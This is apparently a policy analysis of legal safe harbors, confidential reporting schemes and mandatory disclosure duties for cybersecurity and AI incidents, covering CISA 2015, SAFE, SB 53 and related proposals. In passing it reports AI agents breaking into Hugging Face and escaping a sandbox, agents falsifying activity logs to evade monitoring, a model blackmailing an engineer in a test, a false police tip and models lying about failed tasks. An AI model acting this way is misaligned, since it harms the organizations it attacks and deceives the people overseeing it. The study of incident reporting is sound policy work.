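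## Legal safe harbors for reporting, from cyberattacks to AI incidents

The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from explaining a breach afterwards, and can also stop them from warning others while an attack is spreading. In May 2000 an organization through which American financial firms shared security information learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus reached an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS. The organization may have had other reasons for not doing so, but companies at the time had legal reasons to be cautious. A company that reported a weakness in its systems risked revealing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny for cooperating with them, or being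 sued by its shareholders.

Congress created a safe harbor in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Safe harbors differ in whom they protect, which liability they cover, what conditions they set, and how a party can lose the protection. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule, for example, loses the protection of the FAA's waiver.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects companies and public bodies that share two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is technical information that helps identify an attack, such as the internet address of a server that hackers use to control stolen machines. A "defensive measure" is something that counters an attack, such as a software rule that blocks traffic from that address.

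Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the law's main protections. Companies can exchange cyber-threat information with competitors without breaking antitrust law, and they cannot be sued for monitoring their own systems for threats. The shared information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Privileged documents and trade secrets keep their legal protection when shared, and federal agencies may generally use what they receive only for cybersecurity. CISA 2015 also overrides conflicting state laws, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls critical because companies feared costly litigation under many different laws.

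To qualify for legal protection, a company must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. A company that sends the government customer records along with a hacker's address may therefore lose its protection for the records. Companies get the strongest protection from lawsuits by using channels that the Department of Homeland Security has designated.

The Act protects companies from suits that might arise from "the act of sharing itself", as CNAS puts it, but not from suits over the breach. If hackers steal a bank's customer data and the bank tells other banks which server the hackers used, its customers cannot sue it for sharing the server's address, but they can still sue it for losing their data.

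The Act's protection for AI developers is less clear. CNAS notes that the department's guidance, last updated in November 2025, does not mention AI, and that companies are unsure which AI matters the Act covers. If a model discovers a weakness in a widely used program, the developer can probably share it as a threat indicator. The Act probably does not cover a test showing that a model attempts blackmail in a fictional office, because the test describes the model's behaviour, not an attack on a network.

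### The lapses and the federal channel

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress restored it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. After a second, shorter lapse, President Trump signed a retroactive extension on February 3 that ran through September. In September, Congress extended the Act again, until December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

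The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI to it. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). CNAS says he has also tried to remove the liability protections.

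The first lapse offers a rough test of how much the protection matters. A legislative staffer had estimated that threat-information sharing might fall by 80% to 90% without the Act. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the lapse appeared to have had little effect on sharing. Both claims are impressions rather than measurements. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies had contracts that let them keep sharing and could reasonably expect Congress to renew the Act. A permanent expiry might do more damage, but the lapse does not support the staffer's estimate.

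The protection has not guaranteed that companies use the government's own channel either. The department built Automated Indicator Sharing to pass threat indicators between companies and agencies in machine-readable form. Its inspector general reported in 2024 that use of the system had fallen sharply since 2020, although the legal protection had not changed. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) counts the system among the failed promises of centralized information sharing.

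CNAS blames the design of that system and argues that the Act itself worked, because its protections helped the growth of industry groups that exchange threat information. Both views could be right. Even with a safe harbor, companies need a reason to share, such as useful warnings in return. The national database of hospital reports had the same weakness.

Industry groups nevertheless want the protection to continue, partly because of AI. The Treasury Department has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help companies and agencies find and fix software weaknesses quickly. Several associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the Act.

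### A duty to report with protection attached

Sharing information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 instead creates a duty to report cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, and protects companies that comply. The duty will begin only when the agency issues its final rule.

| | 2015 Act | 2022 Act |
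|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Companies and public bodies that share threat information | Companies in critical sectors that report an attack or a ransom payment |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, once the final rule takes effect |
| Deadline | None | 72 hours for a serious incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| Lawsuits | No liability for sharing in the approved ways | No lawsuit based solely on the report |
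| Use in court | Sharing does not waive an existing privilege | Nobody can use the report, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence |
| Use by regulators | Not against the company that shared it | Generally not, if they learned it solely from the report |
| What forfeits protection | Sharing outside the Act's terms | Failing to report, so that the agency has to issue a subpoena |

After Capital One's breach, customers obtained the forensic report, a problem that the 2022 Act's rule on evidence addresses. Under the Act, customers who sue could not use the company's report to the government or a draft of it. They could still obtain server logs and engineers' messages, because those existed for other reasons. Lawyers are likely to argue over documents written both for the report and for another purpose, as they do over the privilege for hospital safety data.

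The 2022 Act also gives companies a reason to report on time. If a company does not report, the agency can request the information and then subpoena it. The agency may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who can act on it. A company that expects the agency to find out about an incident therefore does better to report it than to wait for the agency to demand the facts.

It is too early to know whether companies will respond in this way. The agency proposed its rule in 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The proposal would apply to an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. The agency planned public meetings on it for March and April 2026, then postponed them because the department's funding had lapsed. At the end of September, the law was expected to move forward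 soon, but key details remained uncertain, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

### Whom the White House advice would protect

On November 12, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that had rebuked Anthropic in October, advised federal agencies to relax enforcement over cybersecurity incidents. Reports disagree about who would benefit.

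The task force wanted to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to a Bloomberg report that cited an official who asked not to be named and was relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese version of the same account, adds that the task force told agencies their standards for taking action after a cybersecurity incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The task force asked agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, or possibly longer.

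Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. He quotes the task force, which justifies the relief by referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That reason makes sense for a bank or a hospital that an AI system has attacked, but little sense for the system's developer.

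A Reuters report carried by CNA supports Geller's version. It describes an administration statement that the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The statement separately covers national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, which Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, is working on. The Chinese account also lists Michael's work separately, but it presents the legal relief as an incentive for developers.

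The advice is therefore best read as protecting companies that are attacked, which could include AI companies. In a case like July's, Hugging Face might qualify, but OpenAI, whose agents broke in, would not. The official cited by Bloomberg may have expected the relief to cover developers too, but neither the quoted reason nor the public statement extends it to them.

Agencies do not have to follow the advice, and it does not stop customers from suing. It could still matter because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against companies with poor security, belongs to the task force. As Geller describes it, the relief depends on how the attack happened, not on whether the company reported it. Unless agencies make reporting a condition of relief, a company could escape enforcement without sharing useful information.

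The administration has done less to create a duty for developers. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's unpublished framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. The Hugging Face break-in was one such incident.

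### Proposals for AI developers

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, is the proposal that deals most directly with developers' own reports. It recommends trying out safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting, along with a wider duty to report that would cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

GovAI uses the Hugging Face break-in to show why current reporting duties are inadequate. California has required developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, but state officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

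A developer can comply with a reporting duty by filing a short, vague report, and an official who has nothing to compare it with cannot tell what is missing. A safe harbor could give the developer a reason to be frank, even though the law already requires the report. GovAI's proposal would also let officials check the report, by specifying which data developers must preserve and by requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Without these checks, a developer could receive the protection and still leave out the worst facts.

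Such a trial could borrow its terms from the 2022 Act. A state or federal agency could promise not to use a developer's report in enforcement and to keep it out of court if the developer filed it within 72 hours of discovering the incident and preserved the logs. A developer that made a false statement or deliberately delayed its report would lose the protection. Anthropic would have missed the 72-hour deadline in the Philadelphia case, since it told the police nine days after it found the false tip.

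A trial could also provide the comparison group that ASRS lacked. There are too few leading developers to split into two groups, but an agency could protect reports of one category of incident first and see whether they became more numerous or more detailed than reports in other categories.

Some lawmakers have proposed immunity for the harm itself as a larger reward. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes a mistake. If a doctor used a model to read a scan and the model missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor, but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions.

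To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and tell professionals about the model's known limitations and failures. The developer could omit trade secrets unrelated to safety from these documents. It would have to update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. A developer would lose the immunity for recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

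The RISE Act could lead to better documentation, and patients would still have someone to sue. But a developer would have to publish only the failures it knows about, so one that tests little would have little to disclose and would keep the same immunity as one that tests thoroughly, unless a court found its neglect reckless. The bill also would not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which no professional was serving a client.

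Early versions of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered AI developers legal protection in return for certification instead of disclosure. The state would approve private organizations to examine AI models, and a developer sued for personal injury or property damage could cite its certificate in its defense. This would reward developers for passing an outside examination, which is harder to fake than a report they write themselves. However, developers would choose the organization and might prefer a lenient one.

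The White House has also recommended a national AI law that would protect developers without requiring disclosure. It cautions against letting states penalize developers when someone else misuses their models. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible result to the legal defences that protect gun manufacturers. This protection would reduce a developer's potential losses after reporting misuse, but it would apply equally if the developer reported nothing. It would also not cover an agent that broke into another company during the developer's own tests.

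### Protecting the report but not the harm

Critics of immunity object that a developer who does not have to pay for harm has less reason to prevent it, and that victims lose compensation. The usual reply is that the law can protect the report while leaving liability for the harm in place, as both cybersecurity laws do.

Suppose a developer's AI agent does $10 million of damage to another company. If the developer reports the incident, it has to pay that amount, plus $2 million in fines and legal costs that it would otherwise have avoided. If it doesn't report it, the victim has a 30% chance of tracing the damage and recovering the $10 million.

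| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $12 million | $3 million |
| Protection for the report only | $10 million | $3 million |
| Immunity for the harm and the report | $0 | $3 million |

Only full immunity makes the developer want to report, but it leaves the victim with a $10 million loss and weakens the developer's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a $1 million precaution would have cut the chance of the accident from 20% to 5%. A developer that always pays for the damage it causes would take the precaution because it would lower the damages it could expect to pay by $1.5 million, while a developer with full immunity would save nothing.

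But a developer that can hide its accidents also has too little reason to prevent them. With only a 30% chance of having to pay, the developer saves an average of $450,000 by taking the precaution, less than half of what the precaution costs. Victims who never learn what happened to them also go without compensation. The objection to immunity is sound, but it does not favour leaving things as they are.

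A safe harbor that protects only the report works better if the law also requires reporting and fines concealment. Assuming that the developer pays the fine only if the victim discovers the damage, the fine would have to exceed $30 million without the safe harbor to make silence more expensive than reporting. The safe harbor lowers that threshold to about $23.3 million, which makes the duty to report easier to enforce, but it cannot replace the duty.

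Lawmakers could also waive punishment but keep compensation. An agency might give up its fine, and a statute might rule out punitive damages, which courts award on top of the victim's actual loss, but the victim would still recover the full $10 million. This would remove penalties that deter reporting without leaving the victim to bear the loss. Protection could also depend on the developer telling the victim directly. Otherwise, a company might send a protected report to an agency and leave the victim unaware that they had a claim.

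Keeping the report out of court is harder to reconcile with fairness to victims. Victims can still prove what happened if they can get the logs and question the engineers, though at greater expense. But they may be unable to prove that the developer was careless if its analysis is the only understandable account of why an agent behaved as it did. This problem is likely to be worse with AI models than with bicycles or drugs, because few outsiders could work out the cause from the logs alone.

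When a developer publishes an alignment finding, nobody has yet been harmed, so protecting the publication takes nothing from anyone. But if an agent later threatened a real employee, the employee's lawyer could use a system card like the one describing the blackmail test to show that the developer knew of the danger. A rival that had never run the test would have no such record.

A rule keeping system cards out of court would solve this problem for the developer, but it would deprive the employee of the best evidence of what the developer knew. Courts could instead count a clear warning in the developer's favor. In many American product-liability cases, an adequate warning helps the manufacturer because customers who know about a danger can avoid it. This approach would reward developers for publishing, and the employee could still argue that the developer should have fixed the fault before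 selling the model. It would be less helpful to people who never saw the warning, such as a customer's employee.

### Outside researchers

Concealment looks attractive in the example because the victim has only a 30% chance of finding out. If that chance rose to 60%, the fine needed to make concealment cost more than a protected report would fall from about $23.3 million to $6.7 million. Outside researchers and employees can raise the chance of discovery, but they need their own protection, because a safe harbor that protects OpenAI from a regulator doesn't protect a researcher from being sued by OpenAI.

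Reuters reported that AI companies disclosed some of the agent incidents of 2026 only after independent researchers had discovered them.

A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour usually has to try to make a model misbehave, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. The developer can close the researcher's account, and might also sue or accuse the researcher of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith and in line with rules for reporting flaws responsibly. A promise not to take legal action would not be enough on its own, because a researcher who loses access to the model cannot finish the work.

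In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and testing whether a model deceives its users may not count as security research under the department's definition.

HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with researchers who look for security flaws, tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized, refrain from legal action, and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over the authorized work. The safe harbor covers only systems the adopting company controls. A researcher who tests a developer's model inside another company's product may therefore need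 permission from both.

A developer can make these promises without waiting for a legislature, but it also writes the conditions and could exclude the research most likely to embarrass it. A law could set minimum terms for everyone, though it would have to distinguish research from real attacks. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital should not escape liability by calling it a test. The law could exclude most such cases by requiring researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, avoid other people's data and report promptly.

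### Employees who report their own company

Outsiders can test a model only after they get access to it, so before release, the people most likely to know about an alignment finding work for the developer. They can lose their jobs for disclosing it, and they may have signed agreements to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the terms after the press revealed them.

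Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has barred AI developers from punishing some employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

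These terms are narrow. The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who reported that a model had filed 20 false visa applications would probably not be protected unless the company had also broken the Act.

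A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company. A worker punished for reporting could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

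Such protection pushes the company to report first, since it can no longer count on its staff to keep quiet. The pressure is stronger if the safe harbor ends once officials hear of the incident from someone else. Executives may respond by showing bad results to fewer people, as some companies did with forensic reports on breaches. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would help with this too, because investigators could then reconstruct what happened even if only a few employees had seen the result.

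## Confidential reporting and uniform disclosure applied to alignment findings

Safe harbors mainly protect against lawsuits by people who were harmed. An alignment finding usually has no victim, so a developer that publishes one is more likely to lose customers or draw unwelcome attention from officials than to be sued. Confidential reporting would reduce those risks by hiding the developer's name, and mandatory uniform disclosure would reduce them by making its rivals publish too.

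Confidential reporting and uniform disclosure come from fields with many more reporters. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 100,000 reports in 2023, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A death rate means much the same thing at every hospital, but the rate at which a model deceives people depends on the test its developer chose. Developers also write system cards partly for the public, while a pilot who reports to NASA does not want to be named.

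### What SAFE would collect

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential scheme modelled on ASRS. The alliance had formed on July 27, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It grew from about two dozen organizations to more than 120 within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. In the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the alliance invited public comments and said it wanted to promote learning instead of blame.

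According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits another organization's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The requirement would apply even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation, as agents in a cybersecurity test might.

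| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if there is a credible chance that their data was exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Public reporting is the least binding of these duties. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which gives a cautious legal department many grounds for delay.

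SAFE's list of reportable events comes from cybersecurity and leaves out much of what worries people about AI models. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police might not qualify, because the model sent a message and did not break into anything. The 2025 blackmail test almost certainly would not qualify, because the only company involved was fictional. SAFE would need a broader list of reportable events to collect alignment findings.

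### The federal definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) published broader definitions on October 16, 2026. Their voluntary practices use the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. According to National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator has set. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

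"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and the event is mainly an ordinary cyberattack. The definition also covers events outside cybersecurity, such as unauthorized payments and messages to outsiders, and would probably cover the false police tip.

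The blackmail test is harder to classify. Nobody told Claude Opus 4 to blackmail the engineer, so its action was uninstructed in the agencies' sense, although Anthropic had designed the scenario to elicit it. But the test endangered no real engineer, so a developer could call it a near miss only by counting the risk that the model might later behave the same way in a real office. The definition allows that reading without requiring it, so a developer that would rather not report the test can decide it wasn't a near miss.

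In the agencies' reporting step, the developer first notifies the victims, including organizations whose systems an agent only passed through on its way to another target. The developer then makes any reports the law requires. After that, it may voluntarily send details of an incident or near miss to NIST's AI center and to an NSA center. Those reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Other developers could use that information because it describes the model's tendencies as well as the network vulnerability.

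But the agencies offer nothing in return. *National Law Review* notes that their document does not mention legal privilege, and it advises companies to consider putting lawyers in charge of their investigations. Companies that did this after data breaches often got less useful reports.

### Reporting without immunity

*Axios* points out that SAFE has no safe harbor either. A private alliance could not create one, because only legislatures and enforcement agencies can promise to withhold penalties. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a short commentary, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members agree to preserve.

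Members would keep records of the agent's prompts, the steps it took, the tools it used and the permissions it had. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, while ASRS relies on reporters' own accounts, so SAFE would combine the confidentiality of ASRS with the evidence of an accident investigation. This would make it harder for a company to leave out the worst facts, but it would also give the company more to lose by joining.

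The FAA's immunity waiver excludes accidents, so copying it exactly would not help with the events SAFE was written for. A break-in that damages another company is more like an accident than a near miss. The waiver's terms suit alignment findings better, because a test result is not an accident.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint also cites the company's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than OpenAI had made public.

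OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. If that is right, the suit partly penalizes OpenAI for disclosing the problem. But the state also accuses the company of poor security, stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up, and penalizing those would not penalize candor. Other developers can conclude from the case either that disclosure is punished or that this other conduct is. A confidential report to SAFE would not have protected OpenAI, because an attorney general can demand the underlying records.

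Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, told *Axios* that there had been "very little pushback" to SAFE and that companies wanted to share. Many alliance members sell or depend on security software and already exchange information about threats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which probably hold many of the most important alignment findings, had not joined as of August.

### Hiding a name among a few developers

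Suppose five developers build the most capable models, and SAFE publishes a lesson from one of them without naming the developer. A reader who guesses at random has a 20% chance of being right, and each of the other four developers, knowing it was not the source, has a 25% chance. If the lesson also mentions that the model was unreleased and was tested in May, and only two developers were testing such a model that month, the reader's chance rises to 50%. The analysts could remove these details, but engineers elsewhere may need some of them to look for the same fault.

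A journalist could also call all five developers. Four could truthfully deny that the report was theirs, and would have a commercial reason to do so. The fifth would have to lie or decline to comment, and declining would identify it. Grossman described the same unraveling for sellers of apples, but here it would reveal a developer's name rather than facts about a product. Nobody can question every American pilot this way. The developers could agree never to confirm or deny a report, but every developer that hadn't filed it would be tempted to break the agreement.

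California will face the same difficulty. Starting January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers a yearly report on the serious AI incidents it has reviewed, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the office to combine the incidents and remove names, but this would conceal very little if one or two developers filed all the reports.

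An intermediary could wait until several developers had reported similar problems and then publish one account of them. With so few developers, the wait might be long, and developers that had not reported a problem would get no warning in the meantime.

Sharing the test instead of the event would work better. Suppose a developer discovers that its model, when given a deadline, lies to users about failed tasks. The developer gives the scenario to the intermediary, which passes it to every developer as a test worth running, without mentioning any result. If the intermediary also regularly circulated tests that everyone had passed, receiving a new one would not show that somebody had failed it. Flaws often carry over between similar systems (Stanford CRFM, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, 2025), so rivals would have reason to run the test. SAFE's drafters already have in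 mind publishing reusable tests.

A confidential channel would serve other developers well but customers badly, because a hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one lies about failed tasks. The channel is therefore most useful for findings that developers would otherwise keep to themselves, and is a poor substitute for what they already publish in system cards.

### Who could play NASA's part

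NASA could receive pilots' reports because it understood aviation, had no power to punish pilots and gained nothing from the outcome. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, reported to ASRS after he misheard a controller and flew through the edge of restricted airspace. He notes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Its participating organizations would run the system, and governments could only observe.

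Accascina would like bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, to help define the categories and spread the lessons. These bodies would not see the confidential reports, so someone else would have to hold them.

NIST is the closest American candidate. It has technical staff, it writes standards instead of enforcing them, and it already invites voluntary reports. But the October practices ask developers to share the same information with the NSA, an intelligence agency. NIST also belongs to the Department of Commerce, and a Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions against harm, according to CNA. If it became law, developers would report to the department that judged them, much as pilots did in 1975, when the FAA ran its own reporting scheme.

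The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, already shares safety information among its members. Slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish this kind of continuous exchange from a formal report to a government. The Forum has the expertise to assess alignment findings, but a developer that reported them through the Forum would be disclosing them to its competitors.

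Researchers have also designed intermediaries to handle reports of flaws that outsiders find. Stanford CRFM proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass users' reports to every company affected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative presents a working demonstration of a similar tool, FLARE-AI, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Both were designed for outside researchers, but either could in principle take reports from developers too.

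A trusted recipient would solve only part of the problem. The FAA could waive the sanction that pilots feared most, but a developer has to worry about state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, foreign regulators and its own customers, and no single body can make promises for all of them. A reader commenting on Accascina's essay also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything, while the public knew nothing of several AI incidents until the companies disclosed them. Pilots file reports partly because the FAA may find out anyway, and a developer with a bad result from a private test has much less reason to expect that.

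### Duties to report in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act make some AI reports compulsory. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's reporting duties apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in listed cases, and some deception by a model | Similar to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
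| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; from 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Recipient | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
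| Publicity | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized yearly summary | Yearly reports by the office | No general duty to publish the report |

Reports under these duties go to officials, so the duties do not amount to uniform public disclosure. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may have no access to companies' incident reports in California. Developers also lack the kind of confidentiality found in aviation, because the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and reporting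 does not bring immunity.

Nearly all the triggers also require harm. California makes a partial exception for deception, but with a condition that removes most alignment findings.

### Deception in tests and the Hugging Face threshold

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the condition as it stood in the bill shortly before the governor signed it. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If a developer tests whether its model will disable the monitoring and lie about it, and the model does so, the developer does not have to report the result.

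This exclusion is reasonable because, if every successful provocation were reportable, the developers that tried hardest to provoke their models would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. This is another example of surveillance bias. But developers usually find deception through tests of this kind, so California's duty to report deception doesn't cover most of what they know about it.

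The bill's exclusion applies only to deception in tests designed to bring it out. Some coverage of the Hugging Face break-in made it sound wider. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test measured how well its models could hack.

The break-in fell below the threshold mainly because it didn't kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

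The deception category might still have applied. In late August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That could count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring, outside a test of deception. The state would also have to show that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is debatable. Snow made his statement before METR published its report, so it does not settle whether the category applied.

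Before the bill passed, lawmakers had limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Several proposals would lower the threshold:

- OpenAI asked in August for the law to cover models in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It would count conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise confidential information.
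- Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026).
- California published its recommendations on November 18 (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). They would cut the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, and add continuing assessments by independent auditors.
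- A federal bill that CNA describes would make companies report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

The federal bill comes closest to covering alignment findings. OpenAI's definition would cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but not a model blackmailing an engineer in a fictional office scenario.

If a duty to disclose applies only after a bad result, a company can avoid it by not testing, which is the weakness Polinsky and Shavell identified. A duty that applies whenever a model is released avoids this weakness if it also requires a test. Publishing would not in itself suggest a bad result, since every developer would have to publish for every model, as hospitals do with their death rates.

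SB 53 already imposes part of such a duty. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include these in a system card, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

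But according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures, so they are compulsory but need not be uniform. One developer can publish a rate of deception with the number of runs behind it, another can write that it found no significant concerns, and both may have complied. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats the level of detail in developers' risk frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make.

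### The accord's milestones

The White House accord, a non-binding agreement that six leading technology companies signed in September, could make developers' testing more alike. On December 3 officials met the companies and set dates for some of its commitments, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment in critical areas, so that they do not enter technical systems in unexpected ways.
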